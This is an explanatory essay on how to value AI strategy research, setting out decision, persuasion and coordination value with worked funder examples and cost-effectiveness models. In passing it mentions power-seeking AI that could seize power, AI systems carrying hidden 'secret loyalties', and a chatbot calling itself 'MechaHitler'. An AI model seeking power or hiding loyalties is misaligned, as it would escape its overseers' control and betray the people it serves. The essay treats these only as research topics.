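# Decision value, persuasion value and coordination value of AI strategy research

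## How a value-of-information calculation works

AI strategy research is the study of which goals, interventions and priorities would make the development of advanced AI go well. It produces advice, unlike work that builds or tests AI systems. Writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research in general as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They treated AI strategy as the branch that deals with existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They placed strategy between values research, which is about what is worth wanting, and tactics research, which is about how to execute a given plan. For example, how to divide money among the various existential risks is a question of strategy, while how to foster trust between the American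 and Chinese governments over AI is closer to tactics.

Two of the field's open problems, listed in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), are whether there is a meaningful risk from power-seeking AI before superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people at nearly everything, and which early uses of AI it would be good to speed up or slow down. A funder who thought that fairly modest systems could already seize power would pay for different work from one who expected the danger only later. Few people study such questions full time. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours to the wider field of research on humanity's priorities, probably only dozens of people work on the part that concerns AI.

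Whoever does or pays for a piece of strategy research (its sponsor) could instead spend the money on acting. The standard way to compare these options in decision theory is to calculate the value of information, which is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the evidence minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. When only the sponsor's own choices count, this is the decision value of the research. Research may also be valuable through its effect on other people's choices, but the standard calculation leaves that value out.

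### Terms and formulas

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who is 65% sure of rain has a credence of 0.65 that it will rain. Before new evidence comes in, the credence is a prior; afterwards it is a posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. Take a possible state of the world *s* and a finding *x*. The posterior credence in *s* is the prior credence in *s*, times the probability of *x* if *s* is true, divided by the overall probability of *x*:

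P(s | x) = P(x | s) · P(s) / P(x)

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs across all the possible states, where each payoff counts in proportion to the credence in its state. On the standard theory of choice, as Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, lays it out, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected value. Write *a* for an option and u(a, s) for its payoff in state *s*. Then a choice on the prior alone is worth

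maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

Perfect information is evidence that reveals the true state with certainty. A sponsor who could count on getting it would pick the best option for whichever state turned out to be real, so the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is

EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

The two halves contain the same elements, but the sponsor finds out before choosing in the left half and after choosing in the right half.

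Real studies make mistakes. Sample information is what a particular study, of a particular design and size, would yield: a finding that is likelier in some states than in others, without settling the matter. Its expected value, EVSI, is

EVSI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

A study's EVSI can never exceed EVPI. Health economists, among whom the method is well established, therefore use EVPI as a first screen. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, which concerns trials of alcohol interventions for HIV patients in East Africa, treats a positive EVPI as a necessary condition for running a new trial. For a single unknown, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of partial perfect information as the most that further research on that input could be worth while the other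 inputs stay uncertain. For a strategy funder, that might be the value of knowing when an AI takeoff (a rapid climb in AI's abilities past the human level) would happen, with every other question about AI still open.

### A funder and a proposal

Suppose a funder can back a proposal, such as a campaign for a new rule on AI companies. Backing it is worth +10 if it helps and −10 if it harms, and not backing it is worth 0. The example allows for harm because of the kind of uncertainty the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Rozendal and colleagues quote. He wrote of many key parameters that "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that nobody can yet tell whether increasing them does good or harm on balance.

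Suppose the funder's credence that the proposal helps is 0.6. Backing it then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. This is more than the 0 from not backing it, so without a study the funder backs the proposal, and the decision has an expected value of 2.

With perfect information, the funder would back the proposal only if it helped. There is a 0.6 chance of learning that it helps and gaining 10, and a 0.4 chance of learning that it harms and declining it, which yields 0. The expected value is therefore 6. The funder could expect 2 without the information, so perfect information is worth 4. This gain comes entirely from avoiding the 0.4 chance of losing 10.

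A study that is right 80% of the time, whether the proposal helps or harms, has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 chance of a favourable finding. After such a finding, the funder's credence that the proposal helps rises to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, and backing it is worth about 7.14. After an unfavourable finding, which has a probability of 0.44, the credence drops to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. Backing the proposal would then be worth about −4.5, so the funder declines and gets 0. Choosing after the study is therefore worth 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 0 = 4, compared with 2 without it, so the funder should pay up to 2 for the study.

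A funder who starts at a credence of 0.9 faces the same proposal and the same study, with a very different result.

| | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without the study | Back it, worth 2 | Back it, worth 8 |
| Chance of a favourable finding | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Credence after a favourable finding | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Chance of an unfavourable finding | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Credence after an unfavourable finding | 0.27 | 0.69 |
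| Choice after an unfavourable finding | Decline | Back it |
| Value of choosing after the study | 4 | 8 |
| **Value of the study** | **2** | **0** |
| Value of perfect information | 4 | 1 |

An unfavourable finding lowers the more confident funder's credence from 0.9 to 0.69. But backing the proposal is worthwhile at any credence above 0.5, so neither finding changes what this funder does. The expected payoffs after the two findings average out to the 8 that the funder expected at the start. Perfect information would still be worth 1, because certain proof of harm would stop the grant.

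If the study is right with probability *q* and the funder's credence *p* is between 0.5 and *q*, the study is worth 10 × (q − p). A study that is right 80% of the time is therefore worth 3 to a funder with a credence of 0.5, 2 at 0.6, and nothing at 0.8 or above. By symmetry, it is also worth nothing at 0.2 or below, because the funder would decline whatever the result. At 0.9, a study is worth something only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A study that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.5 to that funder, the same as a study that is right 55% of the time is worth to a funder at 0.5.

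This qualifies an argument that Rozendal and colleagues make for strategy research. They reason that because people working on existential risk do not know which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful, there must be valuable information to gain. Uncertainty is necessary, but the available evidence also has to be strong enough to reverse somebody's decision, and how strong it must be depends on how close the decision was to going the other way. They accept part of this when they say that the information has to be obtainable with reasonable effort and is valuable only if it eventually affects the world.

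A study must also provide evidence about the quantity that determines the choice. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations deciding which AI tools to try, applies EVSI to pilot projects and recommends against any pilot whose EVSI is below its cost, unless there is an independent reason to run it. A "shadow run" exposes the tool's errors but gives no evidence of the value the tool would create, so the framework assigns it an EVSI of zero on the question of value. It may still be worth running for the information it provides about risk.

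When a problem has more than a handful of possible states and findings, analysts use simulation to estimate the value of information. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* compared 24 possible designs for a trial of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. The researchers drew 3,000 sets of plausible values for the unknown inputs, simulated a trial outcome for each set under each design, and used a regression to estimate how much each design would improve the eventual decision. A health economist can take many such inputs from earlier trials and cost records. But a credence of 0.6 that an AI policy helps rests mostly on argument, so any estimate of the value of studying that policy is also weakly supported.

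### Why free information never hurts a lone decider

The study's value to the funder at 0.9 was zero, which is the lowest value a study can have in this kind of calculation. Philosophers usually credit this result to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Scholars already knew of another, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

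The expected value of information cannot be negative before subtracting the money and time spent getting it. The informal reason is that a funder who has seen a study can still do whatever they would have done without it, which has the same expected value as never having seen it. Choosing the best option after seeing the study therefore cannot have a lower expected value. The study can still be a net loss if it takes more money or time than the information is worth.

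Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, give the formal proof in a phrase: "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums" (or at least equals it). They illustrate it with taxes. Imagine a government that wants the highest possible total income and must pick one tax regime for the whole United States. Now let it pick a regime for each state separately. The tailored scheme does at least as well in Alabama, because it uses the best regime for Alabama, and at least as well in Alaska, and so on through Wyoming. So it does at least as well in total. Possible findings play the part of the states, and the sponsor's options play the part of the tax regimes. In symbols, where P(s, x) is the credence that *s* is true and the study finds *x*:

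Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, x) · u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₓ Σₛ P(s, x) · u(a, s)

The left side is the value of choosing after the study and the right side is the value of choosing now. Pettigrew's condition for the left side to be strictly greater is that the person gives positive credence to a finding that would make their original choice no longer the best. The funder at 0.6 meets that condition and the funder at 0.9 does not.

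Information with positive expected value can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case, even when it is true. In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. Then they correctly learn that it is not raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10. They go out, but it is windy, so they get 6 instead of 8. The same thing can happen to the funder who gives the proposal a 0.6 chance of being good. There is a 0.12 chance that the proposal is good and the study comes out against it, which forgoes a gain of 10. There is also a 0.32 chance that the proposal is bad and the study comes out against it, which avoids a loss of 10. The expected gain of 3.2 minus the expected loss of 1.2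 gives the study's value of 2.

The theorem has conditions, and philosophers have found cases that violate them. One condition is that exactly one of the possible findings will turn out to be true. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with a single hand, sixty positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident of "even" when the truth is odd, and the reverse happens at every even position. If the observer were offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, they would sensibly refuse both before looking but always buy the losing one afterward. The case depends on the observer not knowing exactly what evidence they have received. A funder who reads a report can normally tell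 what it concludes, so this exception matters rather little for research funding.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are imprecise, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone who can say only that a proposal's chance of helping lies between 0.3 and 0.8 has imprecise beliefs, and on long-range questions about AI that may be the most a person can honestly say. Pettigrew notes that Good's theorem also fails for Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, in which choosing an option can itself count as evidence about the state of the world.

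### An application to global catastrophes

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the method to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), events that could severely harm or even destroy civilisation worldwide. Its decision tree starts with the choice of whether to do research. Without research, the decision maker chooses whether to invest in reducing a risk while still unsure whether the risk is high or low. With research, the decision maker learns which it is before making the same choice.

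The difficulty lies in the payoffs. The funder's +10 and −10 sat on a single scale, and a study's cost could sit on the same scale. For a global catastrophe that would take a price on civilisation, and the published estimates that Barrett cites run from $10 billion to infinity. He therefore leaves the price out and ranks options by risk reduction per dollar. On this approach, research is worth the largest sum that a decision maker could add to the bill without getting less risk reduction per dollar than before. Let *r* be the amount by which an option cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe and *c* its cost. Mark the best option before research with *b* and the best option after research with *a*. The break-even research budget *w* then satisfies

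r_b / c_b = r_a / (c_a + w)

Solving for *w* and taking the expected value gives Barrett's formula for the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information:

CEEVPI = E[ c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a ]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the option that looks best today costs $100 million and cuts the yearly risk by 1 in a million. Suppose also that research would lead to an option that costs the same but cuts the risk by 1.5 in a million. The research is then worth $50 million, because a cut of 1.5 in a million would cost $150 million at the first option's rate.

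Barrett's illustration has three risks and two remedies. The risks are visible but undiscovered asteroids (roughly a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe a year), dark comets that telescopes tend to miss (between zero and about 1 in 75,000, with a further factor of two either way), and nuclear war (between zero and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000). The first remedy is to track and redirect asteroids, which costs $250 million a year for thirty years, or $7.5 billion, and addresses only the asteroid risk. The second is a year's food for seven billion people, which costs 70 cents a day each, or about $1.8 trillion, and would reduce all three risks. Each remedy cuts the risks it addresses by between 10% and 90%. Barrett drew 10,000 samples from these ranges and compared the remedies both with and without nuclear war included.

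| Barrett's results | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction per dollar, asteroid tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Risk reduction per dollar, food stockpile | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Probability that the stockpile is the better buy | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Adding nuclear war to the analysis reverses the ranking of the remedies and makes research five times as valuable. Barrett takes this as support for studying catastrophic risks together rather than one at a time. He acknowledges that the inputs are notional and that the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on the value of real research.

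The smaller figure, $400 million, is somewhat suspect. Without nuclear war, asteroid tracking is the better buy with a probability of 0.999, so perfect information would almost never change the choice and, by the standard formula, should be worth very little. Barrett acknowledges that his formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same, as long as the research is cheap and removes enough uncertainty. That is hard to justify, because if the same option wins before and after the research, good and bad news about it cancel out on average, and putting the averages into the break-even equation gives a research budget of zero. The $400 million is therefore difficult to interpret as the value of better choices. The $2 billion is more credible because the ranking of the two remedies is in real doubt in that case.

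### One decider, one set of beliefs, no reactions

Barrett's $2 billion is the value of research to someone who could fund either the asteroid programme or the food stockpile and who wants only to reduce the risk of catastrophe as cheaply as possible. Barrett acknowledges that no such person exists. He lists the actual decision-makers: agencies such as NASA with a mandate for one type of risk, grantmakers such as the Open Philanthropy Project, companies outside the field such as Walmart, and individual researchers choosing what to work on. All have limited budgets and other aims. He hopes that a credible assessment would influence them "by various means", but his formula has no term for that influence.

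The formulas also use a single set of credences, P, and a single scale of payoffs, u, so a study's value depends on whose credences and payoffs are used. The study in the funder example is worth 2 to a funder whose credence is 0.6 and 0 to one whose credence is 0.9, and a third funder with different goals might count as +10 what the others count as −10. When these funders share a budget, or when one pays for a study that all of them will read, the calculation gives a separate value for each funder and no way to combine them.

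The calculation also assumes that the payoffs stay fixed while the sponsor learns. As Ahmed and Salow stress, Good's proof requires that making the observation does not affect any event on which an option's success depends. An astronomer measuring an asteroid's orbit can rely on this assumption, but a funder who publishes a study of how AI companies would respond to a new rule cannot, because the companies can read the study and change their plans before the rule arrives. Once other people react to what the decider knows, the guarantee about free information no longer holds. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes, crediting the economist Thomas Schelling, that the value of information can be negative in strategic interactions.

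## Four kinds of payoff from one piece of research

The groups that do AI strategy research control very little of what they study. Forethought, for example, is a non-profit that researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and a staff of about 13. If the research mattered only through how Forethought spends that money, it could improve very little. Strategy researchers most want to improve the choices of AI companies, governments and larger funders. Counting the research's effect on those choices requires three quantities besides decision value.

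### The definitions

Four hypothetical situations differ only in who has seen a study and whether they know that others have seen it. In the first, nobody has seen it. In the second, only the sponsor has. In the third, everyone whose choices matter has seen it privately, without knowing that the others have too. In the fourth, they have all seen it openly, so its finding is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

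Let V be the expected payoff of everyone's choices taken together, by the sponsor's beliefs and goals. Let W be the same thing by the beliefs and goals of some other party. In both cases the beliefs are the ones the person held before the research. Then:

- Decision value = V(sponsor alone) − V(nobody)
- Persuasion value = V(each privately) − V(sponsor alone)
- Coordination value = V(openly) − V(each privately)
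- Public-good spillover = W(openly) − W(nobody), for a party that did not pay

Decision value is the quantity from the standard calculation. Persuasion value is the gain, as the sponsor sees it, when the research changes other people's choices. Spillover is what those people gain, as they see it.

Coordination value is the extra gain that arises only because several parties share a belief and know that the others share it. Suppose two funders would each pay half the cost of a project, but only if confident that the other will pay too. Each receives a favourable study in a private email. Both now think the project is a good idea, but neither expects the other to pay, so neither does. If they had read the same study at a joint meeting, both might have paid. That whole gain would be coordination value, because the private copies changed neither funder's choice.

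The study's total value to the sponsor is the sum of its decision value, persuasion value and coordination value, because each begins where the previous one ends. Spillover counts the same events again, but by their value to someone else.

### A second funder

The sponsor in this example is the earlier funder, who has a credence of 0.9. The study that is right 80% of the time had a decision value of 0 for this funder.

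A second funder in this example has ten times the money, and its support is worth +100 if the proposal helps and −100 if it harms. Its credence that the proposal helps is only 0.3. Backing the proposal is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40, so without a study the large funder declines. A favourable finding would raise its credence to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, which is enough for it to back the proposal. An unfavourable finding would lower its credence to about 0.10, and it would still decline.

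The study's only effect is therefore that, after a favourable finding, the large funder makes a grant it would not otherwise have made. The grant gains 100 if the study favours a helpful proposal and loses 100 if it favours a harmful one. The probability of each outcome depends on whose credence is used in the calculation. The table also includes an observer who has no money to give and thinks the proposal is probably harmful.

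| | Credence that the proposal helps | Expected gain from a correct favourable finding | Expected loss from a mistaken favourable finding | Value of the changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 | **+70** |
| Large funder | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 | **+10** |
| Observer | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 | **−10** |

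The study's persuasion value is 70 and its spillover to the large funder is 10. A study can therefore be well worth funding even if it has no value for its sponsor's own choices. If this one cost 5, a sponsor using the standard calculation would skip it, even though by the sponsor's own beliefs it would do 70 worth of good.

For anyone with a credence of *p*, the changed choice is worth 100 × (p − 0.2). This value is negative when *p* is below 0.2, because someone with that credence would still oppose the proposal after a favourable finding and would regret that the finding persuaded the large funder. If the observer had sponsored the study, the study's persuasion value would have been −10. The observer would have had a reason to keep the study private, even though the large funder would have been better off, by its own beliefs, reading it.

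The three people in the table want the same outcomes and agree on how accurate the study is. People with conflicting goals can disagree just as much. Someone who shares the sponsor's credence of 0.9 but thinks what the proposal would achieve is bad values the changed choice at −70.

### What may be added to what

Adding the 70 and the 10 would be wrong because they are two valuations of the same grant. A total has to use one set of beliefs and goals throughout. The sponsor can add persuasion value to decision value because both use the sponsor's credence. For example, a sponsor with a credence of 0.6 would have a decision value of 2 and a persuasion value of 40, for a total of 42.

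Adding up people's expected gains can be badly misleading when their beliefs differ. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure that it was artificial. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would buy a new pillow for $50, because settling the bet meant cutting the old one open. Each expected to make 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, for a combined gain of $70. But whoever won, the $100 would only change hands and the new pillow would cost $50, so together they were certain to lose $50.

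Brunnermeier and colleagues propose calling a change an improvement only if the total is better under every reasonable belief, meaning each party's belief and every weighted average of them. The study about the proposal passes this test for the two funders, because its total value is positive at every credence between 0.3 and 0.9, rising from 10 to 70. Including the observer extends the range down to 0.1, and the test is then inconclusive because the total changes sign within the range. Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the test for cases in which somebody's beliefs are known to be distorted, as in much financial speculation. Disagreements about AI may have more reasonable causes, but the test is still a useful check on a claim that research benefits everyone.

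Double counting can also happen with a single set of beliefs, when several people can each claim full credit. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit of *x*. Each has an impact of *x*, because the benefit would disappear without it, but the impact of all four together is also *x*. Suppose the large funder would have ignored the study if one of its staff had not passed it to the board. The study's sponsor and that employee can each truthfully say that the 70 would have been lost without them, but their combined impact is 70, not 140.

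### When the sponsor is wrong

The sponsor's figure of 70 is a weighted average of two cases. If the proposal helps, the study has an 80% chance of winning over the large funder, for an expected gain of 80. If the proposal does harm, the study has a 20% chance of misleading the large funder, for an expected loss of 20. The sponsor is 90% confident that the proposal helps, so the average is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 = 70.

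If it is uncertain whether an intervention helps or harms, it is also uncertain whether persuading others to support it helps or harms. Persuasion also raises the stakes. A sponsor who backs a harmful proposal alone loses 10, but if the sponsor's research also brings in the large funder, it helps cause a further loss of 100.

80,000 Hours gives the example of *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich vividly described an imminent global famine. Several governments then took action against population growth. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of getting things like water, ration cards and medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The fears proved greatly exaggerated, and the measures often did great harm. These policies surely had other causes, and 80,000 Hours does not try to estimate how much the book contributed. But given Ehrlich's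 beliefs at the time, the book's persuasion value would have looked enormous.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher sends a memo to only one AI lab. Forethought's *Donate* page, for example, mentions advice to staff at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable systems. If the lab changes a plan because of the memo, the researcher's sponsor gains persuasion value and the lab gains spillover. These two values differ if the sponsor and the lab disagree about the plan. The memo has no coordination value because rival labs do not know about it and the lab cannot count on them to make the same change. If the lab had paid for the same memo, with the same effects, the lab would be the sponsor and its gain would be decision value, so the labels depend partly on who pays.

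A report can be useful even if experts already accept its conclusions. If it leaves every expert's credence unchanged, it has no decision value for them and changes nothing they do separately. But it can still persuade outsiders, such as a minister who did not know what the experts thought, and the experts can learn from it what their peers think. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a survey of experts on thresholds for advanced AI systems, which found general agreement that several stakeholders, rather than just one, should set these thresholds. A respondent who already thought so learned little about thresholds from the result, but did learn that others would support a proposal along those lines. That knowledge has coordination value only if somebody then makes such a proposal and it succeeds because the support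 was known.

The difference between persuasion value and spillover is clearest when advocacy adds no new evidence. Suppose the sponsor skips the study and hires a gifted speaker, who persuades the large funder to back the proposal. Under the sponsor's beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, which is more than the 70 from the study, because a study might come out against the proposal. Under the large funder's original beliefs, it is worth −40. Brunnermeier and colleagues' test is inconclusive here, because the sign changes at a credence of 0.5, which lies between the two funders' credences.

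This case also shows why the definitions use the beliefs people held before the research. If the speaker pushed the large funder's credence up to 0.8, the grant would be worth +60 by the funder's new beliefs, and by that standard any successful persuasion would count as benefiting the person persuaded. With real evidence, using the old beliefs or the new ones gives the same value on average. The study gives the large funder a 0.38 chance of making a grant that it would then value at about 26, for an expected value of about 10, as before.

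Real advocacy usually has more content than this, and a funder can reasonably change its mind after hearing an argument it had never considered. Rozendal and colleagues allow that lobbying could be a better use of money than more research if enough is already known and few people are willing and able to act on it. They also warn against the naive model that anyone who finds something important should try to persuade influential people of it. The sponsor who hires the speaker is following that model, and the figure of 80 is only as reliable as the sponsor's credence of 0.9.

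The last case is a finding that changes nobody's choice when it appears but makes a later agreement more likely. For example, two governments might each privately think some military use of AI is too dangerous to race for, without knowing that the other agrees. An open study confirms the danger, and neither changes its policy. But when they negotiate three years later, each delegation can assume the other sees the danger. If the study raised the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15%, and the sponsor values an agreement at 200, the study was worth 10.

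An evaluator who counted changed choices one year after publication would have found none, because the payoff comes from two governments' choices to sign, and those come later. The payoff is coordination value if each government signed only because it knew what the other believed, and slow persuasion if each would have signed after reading the study privately. No single negotiation could reveal a change of five percentage points, so claims of this kind rest on a theory about how parties come to act together.

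### What people in the field say the work is for

In 2020 Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described two views of what makes AI governance research valuable. Both assume that someone, perhaps a chief executive, a diplomat or a head of state, will eventually make an important decision, and that research should help them make it well. On what he called the product model, the value lies in answering a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model because the use of a working vaccine is clear in advance. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in the expertise people gain by doing the research, the authority it gives them, the contacts they make and the juniors they train.

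Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the research product. For AI safety research, he thought the product accounted for more of the value, but still less than half. He offered no calculation for either figure. His main argument was that planning far ahead is difficult. He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years early would almost certainly fail, but that people who had tried to write one would be better prepared when the time came.

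Dafoe drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, to see early that the world would need to control them. When governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, much depended on espionage, technical details, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few individuals. The example supports the product model more than Dafoe's 80% figure suggests, because Wells contributed a piece of writing that reached someone who acted on it. But it also supports his point that written foresight was not enough.

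Field-building is hard to place among the four payoffs. A well-trained adviser is valuable because somebody later chooses better, so the gain eventually falls under one of the same definitions. But it does not depend on any one finding, so a calculation based on a single study will leave it out. Whether a study has any persuasion value can also depend on its authority. The large funder, with its credence of 0.3, will act on a favourable finding only if it thinks the study is right more than 70% of the time. If the same study came from unknown researchers and the large funder thought it was right only 65% of the time, its credence after a favourable finding would be about 0.44 and it would decline. The persuasion value would drop from 70 to 0, even if the study were just as accurate.

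Dafoe added that most people should still concentrate on producing good research, because the expertise and standing come as by-products. He also expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became urgent and needed written solutions. That has probably begun to happen, because people drafting policies now need answers more than they need a future generation of experts. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, including from AI companies writing their safety policies and government bodies writing public policy. The director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) served as a legal adviser to the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

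Both organisations also continue to invest in people. GovAI aims to prepare the people who make important decisions for the arrival of advanced AI. It pursues this by producing analysis and by training people to fill the shortage of expertise in institutions. A record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes went on to places such as Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. LawAI lists field-building as one of its three core activities, alongside legal research and consulting.

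Statements of purpose differ in whose judgement the research should serve. GovAI writes about giving decision-makers more clarity and less uncertainty, which is close to the definition of spillover, where they choose better by their own standards. Rethink Priorities, which researches AI among other causes, sets a similar aim in its *2025 results*, to help institutions make informed decisions. But it also wants to steer transformative AI toward broadly beneficial outcomes, so it has a view about where those decisions should lead. In 2026 it also plans to prepare to inform decisions about how to divide new philanthropic money.

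Forethought is more openly concerned with persuasion value. For 2026, it wants to ensure that its research quickly leads to action. One of its priorities is preventing AI-assisted coups, and it plans to work with companies on safeguards and support technical research on detecting "secret loyalties" in AI systems. Forethought says it influenced 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's most pressing problems and the creation of a venture capital fund for safe AI. These claims come from a page that asks for donations and, like most evidence of influence, they show that choices changed but not that the new choices are better.

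80,000 Hours points out that, besides governments and AI companies, strategy researchers can influence grantmakers, non-profit founders and people who build new fields, whose priorities eventually reach the decision-makers. A study can therefore have persuasion value through several intermediaries, but each additional step makes it harder to tell what the study contributed.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) describes research whose payoff is almost entirely persuasion. Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release one with an illegible problem because they do not see it. Solving a legible problem could therefore do harm by bringing the release forward while illegible problems remain. Making an illegible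 problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. On this view, a paper that teaches its author nothing can still be extremely valuable if it gets leaders and policymakers to see a danger they had missed.

Several readers objected to the premise that leaders would hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies under competitive pressure to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that is right, explaining the danger to those leaders has little persuasion value, because they would understand it and go ahead anyway. An explanation might still help if it reached people with the power to stop them, or if each company was going ahead only because it believed its rivals would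 not stop.

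## The value of changing a funder's or a government's choice

A sponsor who hopes to influence how others spend their money has to guess how likely they are to listen and how much better their choices would then be. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* gives a method for combining these guesses. Rethink Priorities built it for global health and animal welfare, where researchers can compare programmes on a common scale, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Most of the same inputs also matter for research on AI.

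### How the model works

In one example, a funder gives away $1 million a year and averts one DALY for every $1,000. A research group hopes to move this money to programmes that avert a DALY for $100.

The group must first find such a funder and get it to cooperate. Rethink Priorities does not state the probability of this in its health examples, but the results imply 95%. A group that already works with the funder can assume 100%. A group that wants to reach a very large donor should assume a lower probability, because there are few such donors.

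The research must then reach a conclusion that calls for a change. The example puts the chance of this at 90%, since some research only confirms that the funder's current programme is the best available. The funder must also act on the conclusion, and the example assumes a 30% chance of that. Multiplying the three chances gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.2565, so the project has about a one in four chance of changing anything.

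The next input is the money the funder could redirect, which is its yearly giving times the share it is free to move. This funder is free to move all of it, so the project shifts an expected $256,500 a year. At $1,000 per DALY, that money averts about 257 DALYs, and at $100 it averts 2,565, a gain of about 2,309. Assuming a 1% chance that the group is wrong about which programme is better lowers the expected gain to 2,262.

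Rethink Priorities multiplies this by the number of years the funder would have taken to make the same change without the research. The example assumes one year.

The last input is the cost. The project takes 2.5 staff members eight weeks, and finding the funder takes another quarter of a staff-year. At $181,000 per staff-year, the total is (2.5 × 8/52 + 0.25) × $181,000, or about $115,000. Dividing by 2,262 DALYs gives $51 per DALY, close to the $50 that Rethink Priorities reports. The funder's money doesn't count because the funder would have spent it anyway.

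In symbols, let *f* be the chance of finding the funder, *r* the chance that the research calls for a change, and *a* the chance that the funder acts. Let *M* be the money it could move each year, c₀ and c₁ the cost per DALY before and after, *p* the chance that the change is an improvement, and *T* the years of credit. Then

DALYs averted = f · r · a · M · (1/c₁ − 1/c₀) · (2p − 1) · T

Another example has the same inputs, except that the funder starts at $20,000 per DALY and moves to $250.

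| | From $20,000 to $250 | From $1,000 to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted by the affected money before the change | 13 | 257 |
| DALYs averted by the affected money after the change | 1,026 | 2,565 |
| Expected gain when p is 99% | 993 | 2,262 |
| Cost of the project | $115,000 | $115,000 |
| **Cost per DALY, recomputed** | **$116** | **$51** |
| Cost per DALY, as published | about $89 | about $50 |

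The inputs that Rethink Priorities lists give $116 per DALY, not the published $89. The published figure uses a project cost of $88,000, which would be right if finding the funder took a tenth of a staff-year instead of the listed quarter. Rethink Priorities cites this example and one other as evidence that research can compete with the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, at $50 to $100 per DALY. At $116, this example falls outside that range.

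### Large funders and efficient funders

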